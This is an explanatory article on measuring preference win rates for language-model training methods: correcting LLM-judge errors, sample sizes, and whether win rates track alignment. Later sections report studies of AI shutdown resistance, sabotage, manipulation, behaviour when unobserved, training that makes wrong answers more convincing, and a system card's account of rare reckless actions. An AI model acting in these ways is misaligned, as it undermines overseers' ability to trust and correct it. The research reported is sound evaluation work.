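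Comparing two training methods through a shared opponent takes more comparisons than comparing them directly. On TL;DR, DPO beat the shared opponent 61% of the time and PPO 57%. Detecting a real gap of that size with 80% probability takes about 2,400 prompts per method, or fewer if both methods tend to win on the same prompts. If DPO wins 54% of direct comparisons with PPO, as those rates imply, about 1,200 direct comparisons are enough.

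### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

None of these calculations accounts for the judge's errors. If people have labelled some of the pairs, researchers can estimate how often the judge is wrong and use that to estimate the win rate that people would have given. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

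Leave ties aside for now, and let θ be the true win rate, meaning the rate according to people. The judge recognizes a share *q*₁ of the true wins (its sensitivity) and a share *q*₀ of the true losses (its specificity). It reports a win either when it recognizes a true win or when it mistakes a true loss for a win, so the observed win rate is

*p* = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

Solving for θ gives

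θ = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

The table applies this to two judges that both report a win rate of 60% on 100 pairs.

| | Right on 75% of wins and 75% of losses | Right on 85% of wins and 65% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| True wins | 70 | 50 |
| True wins that the judge calls wins | 52.5 | 42.5 |
| True losses that the judge calls wins | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Observed win rate | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement with people | 75% | 75% |

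The two judges give the same win rate and agree with people equally often, yet the model is well ahead of the chosen responses in one case and level with them in the other. Researchers therefore need separate error rates for wins and losses to correct a win rate.

The denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is called Youden's index, or *J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Both judges in the table have a *J* of 0.5, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of two points in the corrected one. The error rates are also uncertain, because they come from a limited number of human labels. If *m*₁ of the labelled pairs are true wins and *m*₀ are true losses, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

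[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Suppose the 75% judge compares 1,000 pairs, and people label another 200, of which 140 are wins and 60 are losses. The corrected win rate is 70%, with a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The 200 human labels alone would have given 70% with a margin of about 6 points. The correction removes the judge's bias, but researchers would have done better here to use only the human labels.

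Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at recognizing wins and losses, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited verdicts and a true win rate of 50%. A judge that is right 90% of the time helps when the true win rate is between 17% and 83%.

The researchers tested the method on Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, including GPT-4, Vicuna-13B and LLaMA-13B. They compared each model's answers with those of randomly chosen opponents, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes to estimate its errors. Over 100 random splits of the data, the raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

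Seven judges tested on Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B all fell short of the accuracy needed to beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough, so the same judge can be good enough for one set of comparisons but not for another.

### Correcting wins, ties and losses

With three outcomes, a three-by-three table replaces the two error rates. The invented values below describe a judge that avoids declaring ties and usually records them as wins.

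| People's verdict | Judge says win | Judge says tie | Judge says loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Tie | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Loss | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Suppose the judge reports 50% wins, 14% ties and 36% losses, and that it labels 20% of true ties and 10% of all other pairs as ties. If *t* is the true tie rate, then 0.20*t* + 0.10(1 − *t*) = 0.14, so *t* is 40% and the other 60% of pairs are true wins or losses. The judge labels 80% of true wins, 50% of true ties and 20% of true losses as wins. If *w* is the true win rate, then 0.80*w* + 0.50(0.40) + 0.20(0.60 − *w*) = 0.50, so *w* is 30% and the true loss rate is also 30%. Counting each tie as half a win, the model's true score against the chosen responses is 50%, but its score from the judge's labels is 57%.

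Lee and colleagues describe the general method, which inverts the table as a matrix. They tested it on simulated ratings with six categories, 1,000 items and 200 labels. The judge put 312 items in a category that really had 250. The correction brought the average estimate down to 264 but raised the standard error from 2 items to 12.

Ties are likely to be the hardest category to correct. In the example, if the judge's tie rate were 13% instead of 14%, the estimated true tie rate would fall from 40% to 30%. With real judges, the estimate can be even more sensitive to such errors. In the Search Arena comparison, GPT-4.1 called a tie in about 9% of the battles that people had judged to be ties and 2% of the others. An error of one percentage point in its tie rate would change the estimated true rate by about 15 points.

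A judge that scores each response separately may produce more informative ties. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, reanalysed a public dataset in which GPT-4.1-nano was the judge and GPT-5, rather than people, supplied the reference labels. GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores on 12 of 14 prompts when the two systems were nearly identical, but on only 2 of 20 when one was deliberately unhelpful.

Researchers who only need the half-tie score can avoid inverting the table. Sood instead estimates the average true score for each verdict the judge can give. In the example, pairs that the judge calls wins have an average true half-tie score of 68%, ties 50% and losses 25%. Weighting these averages by how often the judge gives each verdict (50%, 14% and 36%) produces the correct score, 50%. This estimate is more stable because no step divides by a small number. Sood warns that the margin of error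 must include the uncertainty in these averages, since they come from a small labelled sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the win rate without estimating separate error rates. Suppose GPT-4 judges 1,000 pairs, giving a win rate of 60%. People and GPT-4 both judge another 100 pairs drawn at random from the same source, and the win rate on these pairs is 63% by GPT-4's judgments and 55% by people's. GPT-4's win rate was 8 points too high, so PPI subtracts 8 points from 60% and gives 52%.

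A refinement called PPI++ chooses how much to rely on the judge:

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled pairs − judge's rate on the labelled pairs)

With λ = 1, this is ordinary PPI and again gives 52%. With λ = 0, the judge's verdicts drop out of the formula and the estimate is 55%. PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. That λ is close to 0 when the judge's verdicts are only weakly correlated with people's. The formula also works with half-tie scores, since it only uses averages.

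In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the sensitivity and specificity correction whenever the judge is imperfect, and that no standard method can do better than PPI++ on win-or-lose data. Their variance formulas can be used to calculate how many human labels alone would give the same precision as 100 human labels combined with unlimited verdicts from a judge. The table assumes a true win rate of 50%, no ties, and a judge equally good at recognizing wins and losses.

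| Judge's agreement with people | Sensitivity and specificity correction | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 15 labels | 78 labels | 115 labels |
| 75% | 33 | 100 | 133 |
| 85% | 96 | 167 | 196 |
| 90% | 178 | 250 | 278 |
| 95% | 426 | 500 | 526 |

The 68% row is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3% of 39,716 Arena comparisons without ties. With such a judge, even PPI++ saves only about one human label in eight.

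Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 414 to 494 votes for each pair of models. They kept 10% of the votes as human labels and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the raw win rate's 90% interval never contained the true win rate when GPT-4o-mini judged Claude against Gemini 2.5 Pro, or when either judge compared Claude with Qwen3-235B. The PPI++ intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time and were 27 to 30 points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the sensitivity and specificity correction.

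The comparison overstates how well PPI++ did. Without a judge, 41 to 49 human labels would give a 90% interval about 25 points wide, so the judges' verdicts didn't improve the estimate. The judges were too inaccurate, with an estimated *J* between 0.14 and 0.46.

PPI also helps only if the judge compares some pairs that people haven't labeled. In the PRO study, people seem to have judged every pair that GPT-4 judged, so GPT-4's verdicts add nothing to an estimate of what people preferred. They could have helped if GPT-4 had also compared responses to a thousand other HH prompts.

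### When the corrections fail

PPI assumes that the labelled pairs are a random sample of the comparison it corrects. Suppose researchers label pairs from a model with a true win rate of 70%, and the judge correctly identifies 75% of wins and 75% of losses. The judge's estimate is 60%, so PPI adds 10 points. If they reuse this correction for another model with a true win rate of 50%, the judge's estimate is already correct at 50%, but PPI raises it to 60%. The sensitivity and specificity correction would still give 50%, because the judge's error rates have not changed. Lee and colleagues prefer that correction for this reason, and their simulations show the same pattern.

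But a judge's error rates often differ between models. Suppose method A writes long answers and has a true win rate of 50% against the chosen responses, while method B writes short ones and has a true win rate of 55%. The judge is biased toward long answers, so it is right on 85% of A's wins and 65% of A's losses, but on 75% of both B's wins and B's losses. Its verdicts give win rates of 60% for A and 52.5% for B. If researchers correct both figures with B's error rates, they get 70% for A and 55% for B, which doubles A's false lead from 7.5 to 15 points.

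Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. The judges marked each answer right or wrong instead of comparing pairs, but the correction formula is the same. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge.

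| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Using the same error rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Estimating the rates separately gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overestimated its lead, and the interval did not contain the true value.

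On maths questions the two models were nearly equal, and the judges' *J* values did not differ significantly between them. Correcting with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 9 points when Mistral Large was the judge and by 6 when Gemma 4 was, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ was within about a point of the truth. Fiedler advises researchers to report *J* for each model, with a margin of error, and to make weaker claims when *J* is low or differs between models. A small difference in *J* is reassuring, but the maths result shows that shared error rates can still give a wrong result.

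Researchers can also estimate errors separately for groups of pairs, such as long and short answers. This reduces the problem if the judge's accuracy depends on length, but each group needs its own labels. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) grouped answers by the judge's confidence. They also kept the estimated error rates within a range that the human labels made plausible, so that a few unlucky labels could not push them to extreme values. Limiting the range adds a little bias but reduces noise. Their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and helped most when labels were scarce.

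All of these corrections treat the human labels as correct, so errors from careless or inconsistent labelling carry over into the corrected win rate. *BayesJudge* (2026) relaxes this assumption by giving each human rater a separate three-by-three error table for wins, ties and losses. It models the language model judge's position bias as a term that changes sign when the two responses are swapped.

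### How many human labels are needed?

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, and sets 15 as the absolute minimum for PPI. Researchers must draw the labelled pairs at random and not use them to improve the judge's prompt, because a judge adjusted to those pairs would look more accurate on them than it is on others. Most PPI methods also assume that researchers decide which comparisons to run without looking at earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) presents a ranking method that stays valid when researchers choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes.

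Thirty human labels are enough to run the correction, but not to measure a win rate precisely. Alone, they give a margin of error of about 18 points near a win rate of 50%. Adding unlimited verdicts from a judge that agrees with people 85% of the time reduces the margin to about 13 points. For a margin of 5 points, researchers need about 385 labels without a judge. With a judge, they need about 335 if it agrees with people 68% of the time, 196 if it agrees 85% of the time and 138 if it agrees 90% of the time.

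With a limited number of verdicts, the saving is smaller. If people label *m* of *N* judged pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, PPI++ makes the labels worth about

*m* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *m*/*N*))

For example, when ρ² is 0.49, which corresponds to 85% agreement at a win rate of 50%, 100 labels among 1,000 judged pairs give the same precision as about 179 labels without a judge. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and abandoning it below 0.2. At a win rate of 50%, these thresholds correspond to about 82% and 72% agreement, so GPT-5.2's 68% on Arena votes would be too low.

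The correction is needed even when a judge agrees closely with people. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 with people, which many researchers would describe as almost perfect. When there was no real difference, tests on its uncorrected verdicts still found a significant one about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

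## Is a higher win rate evidence of better alignment?

If a high win rate has a narrow margin of error and matches the verdicts people would give, it shows that people prefer the model's answers to the opponent's on the tested prompts. Whether the model is also better aligned depends on how closely those preferences match the behaviour developers want. They match it fairly well for everyday helpfulness, but much less well for rare harms and behaviour under pressure.

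### The case for win rates

The main argument for win rates is mathematical. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) asked which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone, and they set two conditions.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each always give the same answer. It requires the score to rise with the probability that a rater prefers the model's answer. Otherwise a model could score well by writing only answers that people dislike.

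Prevalence-consistency requires weighting each answer's score by how often the model writes that answer. If a model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, its score must be 90% of A's score plus 10% of B's. The same rule applies to the prompts and to the opponent's responses.

Together, the conditions allow only one kind of score. Prevalence-consistency turns any model's score into a weighted average of single cases, and preference-consistency fixes the score in each case:

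score = average of *h*(probability that a rater prefers the model's answer to the opponent's)

The average is over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers, and *h* is any strictly increasing function. If *h* leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate.

However, the proof also covers measures other than the ordinary win rate, and the choice of *h* can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of winning on every prompt, while model B has a 99% chance on half the prompts and a 20% chance on the rest. A has the higher win rate, 60% against 59.5%. But if *h* converts each probability to log odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), B has a much higher average, 1.60 against 0.41. The framework also leaves out ties.

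The average score from a reward model meets both conditions only if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If 60% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, that model requires about 78% to prefer A to C. Real preferences need not follow this pattern, and some are even circular, with majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

Zhang and Ranganath also derive how much a model can gain by imitating chosen responses. When one model wrote both responses in each pair, a perfect imitator's win rate against that model is 50% plus twice the variance of the win rates of the model's individual answers. If those win rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance is 1/12 and the imitator wins 67% of the time. If all the answers are equally good, imitation gains nothing.

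### Ranking the dataset's own pairs

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in a preference dataset for which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. It fails prevalence-consistency, even though it seems a natural test of DPO, which trains on this contrast. It fails because the model may almost never write either response.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most preference-trained models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. On one validation set, four released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, ranked only 40% to 42% correctly, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. With perfect training, at typical strengths of the drift penalty, they would have ranked at least 93% correctly without the adjustment.

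Much of this gap comes from the starting model. Suppose it gives the rejected response a log-probability 50 higher than the chosen one, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. Training narrows the difference from 50 to 20. DPO's formula multiplies the improvement of 30 by β to get 3, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95% for the chosen response. The training loss for this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05, close to its minimum of zero, yet the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on HH with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the starting model's wrong rankings when its held-out loss was lowest.

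They also had GPT-4 judge 500 of the model's answers at various stages of training. Early on, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the model moved further from the starting model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. This supports Zhang and Ranganath's argument, but not independently, because both also worked on this study.

Researchers still use closely related measures. *MixDPO* (2026) reports an AlpacaEval win rate and the difference in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred responses. Measuring this difference requires no judge, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it could grow while the answers get worse.

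### What doctors prefer and what they consider safe

Zhang and Ranganath's proof takes the raters' preferences as given. If raters prefer an unsafe answer, a score that meets both conditions must reward it. Raters may prefer such an answer because they miss the danger. Wen and colleagues showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), more than 736 clinicians made 26,804 blind comparisons of answers to medical questions. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with −1 or below counting as a failure. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest preference score, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which it would beat in about 52% of direct comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. But 18.0% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness ratings were failures, compared with 7.2% of Gemini's.

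Those two rates are not strictly comparable, because the models answered different sets of questions. The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but the results it lists for 12 models give about −0.06. Based on those results, a model's popularity is almost no help in predicting how often clinicians find it harmful.

Individual votes look much better. The clinician's preferred answer had a lower harmlessness rating than the other answer in only 4.0% of comparisons, and an equal rating in another 42%. Elhassan and colleagues count those equal-rating votes as carrying no positive safety signal, but choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is reasonable. Clinicians can avoid choosing the less safe answer and the model they prefer can still fail often, because a vote doesn't record whether both answers were safe or both were dangerous.

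### Rare failures disappear in an average

A model could win 70% of its comparisons and still give dangerous help on 1% of prompts. Even if the judge marks every dangerous answer as a loss, replacing them all with winning answers would raise the win rate only to 71%. Detecting this difference between two models with 80% probability would take about 33,000 prompts for each. A second model that never gave dangerous help but won 68% of its comparisons would have a lower win rate than the first.

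Checking each answer for danger is a far better way to find dangerous answers than measuring the win rate. If a model gives dangerous help on 1% of prompts, a test with 300 prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous answer. If the same model handles a million similar requests a day, it gives dangerous help about 10,000 times a day.

Pairwise labels don't record how severe a failure is, and a different *h* in Zhang and Ranganath's formula cannot solve this. If one answer always loses because it is dull and another always loses because it could get someone killed, both have the same probability of being preferred, so every choice of *h* gives them the same score. If the judge is asked only which answer is more helpful, a dangerous answer may even win.

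Failures can also cluster in one part of a test, where an average over all the questions can hide them. Clinicians found that 89.9% of answers about heart traces (ECGs) failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with only 0.5% of answers about endocrinology.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A pooled win rate on HH combines two kinds of win, because "chosen" means more helpful on some prompts and less harmful on others. These criteria can conflict. If someone asks how to read a partner's private messages, the more helpful reply explains how and the less harmful one declines.

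The invented example below uses the proportions of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, about 73% for helpfulness and 27% for harmlessness.

| | Win rate on helpful part | Win rate on harmless part | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Method A | 70% | 30% | 59% |
| Method B | 55% | 70% | 59% |

Both methods raise the pooled rate by nine points, but A makes the model much worse on the harmless part, while B improves it on both parts. The pooled rate also depends on the mix of prompts. With equal numbers from each part, A would have 50% and B 62.5%. Separate rates, like those in *Safe RLHF*, avoid both problems.

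Afzali and colleagues named both goals in the judge's prompt, which left the judge to decide how much each one counts. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked four language models, acting as judges, for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the models being judged, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.73 with safety. Most of those models had nearly the same safety score, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a reader couldn't tell from the overall score alone which models were safer.

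### Raters who disagree with the majority

A win rate of 70% could mean that all raters prefer the model's answers on 70% of prompts, or that 70% of raters prefer them on every prompt and the other 30% never do. In the second case, the model consistently serves a minority worse. If researchers take a majority vote on each prompt before counting wins, that model's win rate becomes 100%, which hides the minority's disagreement.

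Published data often isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority of preference datasets have one rater per pair or release only the combined label.

Training can enlarge the majority's advantage. With full information about raters' views, ideal preference training multiplies the odds of the majority's preferred response by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β), where α is the share of raters who prefer it. With α at 60% and β at 0.1, the odds grow about 58-fold. A model that initially wrote the two responses equally often would then write the majority's preferred response about 98% of the time. The 40% of raters who prefer the other response would almost never see it, even though the majority's response would still win 60% of votes.

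Not every disagreement reflects a real minority view. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. They suggest that people may have no real preference about routine facts or stock greetings. Asking the same raters again would help identify real disagreements, because people with a settled view should give the same answer twice.

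### Behaviour that the test prompts do not reach

A win rate describes a model's performance only on the prompts used in the test. In the usual test on HH or TL;DR, these come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Even the HH prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour are only short conversations. Winning on one of them is little evidence that a model will follow instructions through a day's work with software tools, or behave the same way when it believes nobody is watching.

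Even a modest change in the prompts can affect the results. In the clinicians' data, the share of harmlessness failures was 22% on shorter case descriptions and 37% on longer ones.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions, simulated tools and users who repeatedly pressure the model. In one scenario, a user presents a flawed business plan and claims experience with a startup accelerator. A model passes if it maintains its criticism despite the claimed authority. Other scenarios cover manipulation, resistance to shutdown and sabotage. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversations, and its scores correlated at 0.84 with people's average ratings on 50 scenarios. Pass rates ranged from 43% for Mistral Large 3 to 90% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

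The pass rate is also an average, but each scenario defines the behaviour that counts as a failure, so researchers can count each kind of failure. The test is not direct evidence of what a model does when unobserved, because the model might recognize the simulation.

Petrova and Burden found that models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on most others, with self-preservation as the main exception. If this pattern reflects a common factor in alignment, a win rate might track it, but they did not test that. General ability could also produce the same pattern among models of very different quality.

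### Is a win rate good enough for comparing training methods?

Researchers can reply that they use win rates to choose between training methods, and that certifying a finished model is a separate job. This fairly answers the complaint about long tasks and unobserved behaviour, because a paper on a small change to DPO doesn't need to test for sabotage. The reply also partly answers the problem of rare failures, provided someone looks for them before releasing a model.

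A pooled win rate doesn't help with conflicting goals or minority views, and it can lead researchers to choose the method that makes the model more harmful. Papers also often claim more than that one method beats another. Feuer and colleagues cite work that claims less harm, better reasoning or more accurate answers but relies mainly on preference benchmarks. *MixDPO* uses its win rates to evaluate "overall alignment performance".

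The reply also depends on win rates being a reliable way to compare methods. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, report that more than 90% of recent papers on preference training rely only on AlpacaEval for their results. They compared AlpacaEval's length-controlled ranking with the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, first for all pairs of models and then only for pairs with similar AlpacaEval scores. The last column gives the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, calculated from Kendall's tau and ignoring ties.

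| Pairs of models | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 93% |
| Less than 10 points apart | 0.73 | 87% |
| Less than 5 points apart | 0.52 | 76% |
| Less than 2 points apart | 0.20 | 60% |

New methods typically report gains of about 2 points, and at that gap the benchmark agrees with the human ranking only slightly more often than chance. Sampling error must explain part of this, since 805 prompts give a margin of error of about 3 points, and the human ranking has errors too, but these explanations don't make the benchmark more useful for judging a 2-point gain. Arena-Hard did about as badly on models less than 2 points apart, with a tau of 0.21.

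Win rates against a single opponent can be a poor guide to how models rank overall, even when people are the judges. Xu and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena to rank models by their win rates against one model. The rank correlation (tau) with the official Arena ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58, depending on the opponent, and was lowest with the version of GPT-4 that AlpacaEval uses. These rankings used far fewer votes than the official one, which must also have lowered the correlation.

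### Do win rates predict other measures of alignment?

Agreement with Chatbot Arena shows only that one measure of preference predicts another. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) compared win rates with a different skill, the ability to judge answers. GPT-4o judged the answers of 15 models, and the same models were then tested on how often they chose the same answer as GPT-4o from a pair. Models with higher win rates tended to agree with GPT-4o more often, with a rank correlation of 0.97 on Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.84 on AlpacaEval's.

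Those figures exclude more than half of the pairs, because GPT-4o's verdict on them changed when the order of the answers changed. With all pairs included, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.74. GPT-4o's preferences also determined both scores, so the result mainly shows that models whose answers GPT-4o prefers tend to prefer the same answers as GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues turned the judging task into a benchmark, AlignEval, and compared several benchmarks with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking of 23 models.

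| Benchmark | What it measures | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 0.92 |
| Arena-Hard | Win rate | 0.91 |
| AlignEval, Claude's labels | Agreement with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a judge | 0.89 |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o's labels | Agreement with GPT-4o as a judge | 0.86 |
| AlpacaEval | Win rate | 0.76 |

IFEval, a program that checks whether a model followed precise instructions, predicted human preferences at least as well as either win rate did. Combining it with AlignEval raised the correlation to 0.95. But Liu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the general ability to follow instructions and give helpful answers, so the study is evidence about helpfulness. They also warn that a developer could raise a model's AlignEval score by training it to judge well, without making it better aligned.

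Feuer and colleagues proposed calling one model better aligned than another if it does better on tests of safety, instruction following and world knowledge, which they used to measure harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. World knowledge is a crude measure of honesty, since a model that does well on factual tests can still give deceptive answers. The table shows how DPO changed three small models, each first trained on a different dataset.

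| Starting data | Arena-Hard score | Safety | Instruction following | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 to 12.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 to 40.8 | +5.0 | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 to 13.8 | +0.6 | −2.0 | −1.8 |

The win rate rose sharply in every case, and safety rose by much less. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error, but the losses in world knowledge are too large to be explained by chance. None of the three models became better aligned by the researchers' definition.

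Part of the reason may be that the judge gives tone more weight than accuracy. When Feuer and colleagues changed an important fact in every answer by their top model, its Arena-Hard score fell by 13%. Making the answers sarcastic without changing the facts lowered the score by 96%. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and newer judges are much better at recognizing wrong answers, so the gap may have narrowed since 2024.

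### What Anthropic reports about its 2026 models

A system card is a developer's report on the abilities and risks of a new model. The main alignment results in Anthropic's 2026 cards come from tests of behaviour rather than preference win rates. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes reports from pilot use, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of the training data and an automated behavioural audit. The audit covers cooperation with misuse and inappropriate refusal to cooperate under separate headings, so readers can see if a model improves on one but gets worse on the other.

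*Automated Behavioral Audit*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes how Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user, invents the results of tool calls and can rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour.

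Like a win rate, the audit lets Anthropic compare models. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and later reported a slight regression for Claude Mythos 5.1. The audit also shares some weaknesses with win rates, because a language model does the scoring and the scenarios are simulated.

Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview opens with a section on rare, reckless actions by a highly capable model. The card, as quoted in *Section 4a* of the outside summary, describes the model as the company's best-aligned yet "by a significant margin", but also probably its greatest alignment-related risk. It misbehaved less often than earlier models but could do more damage when it did.
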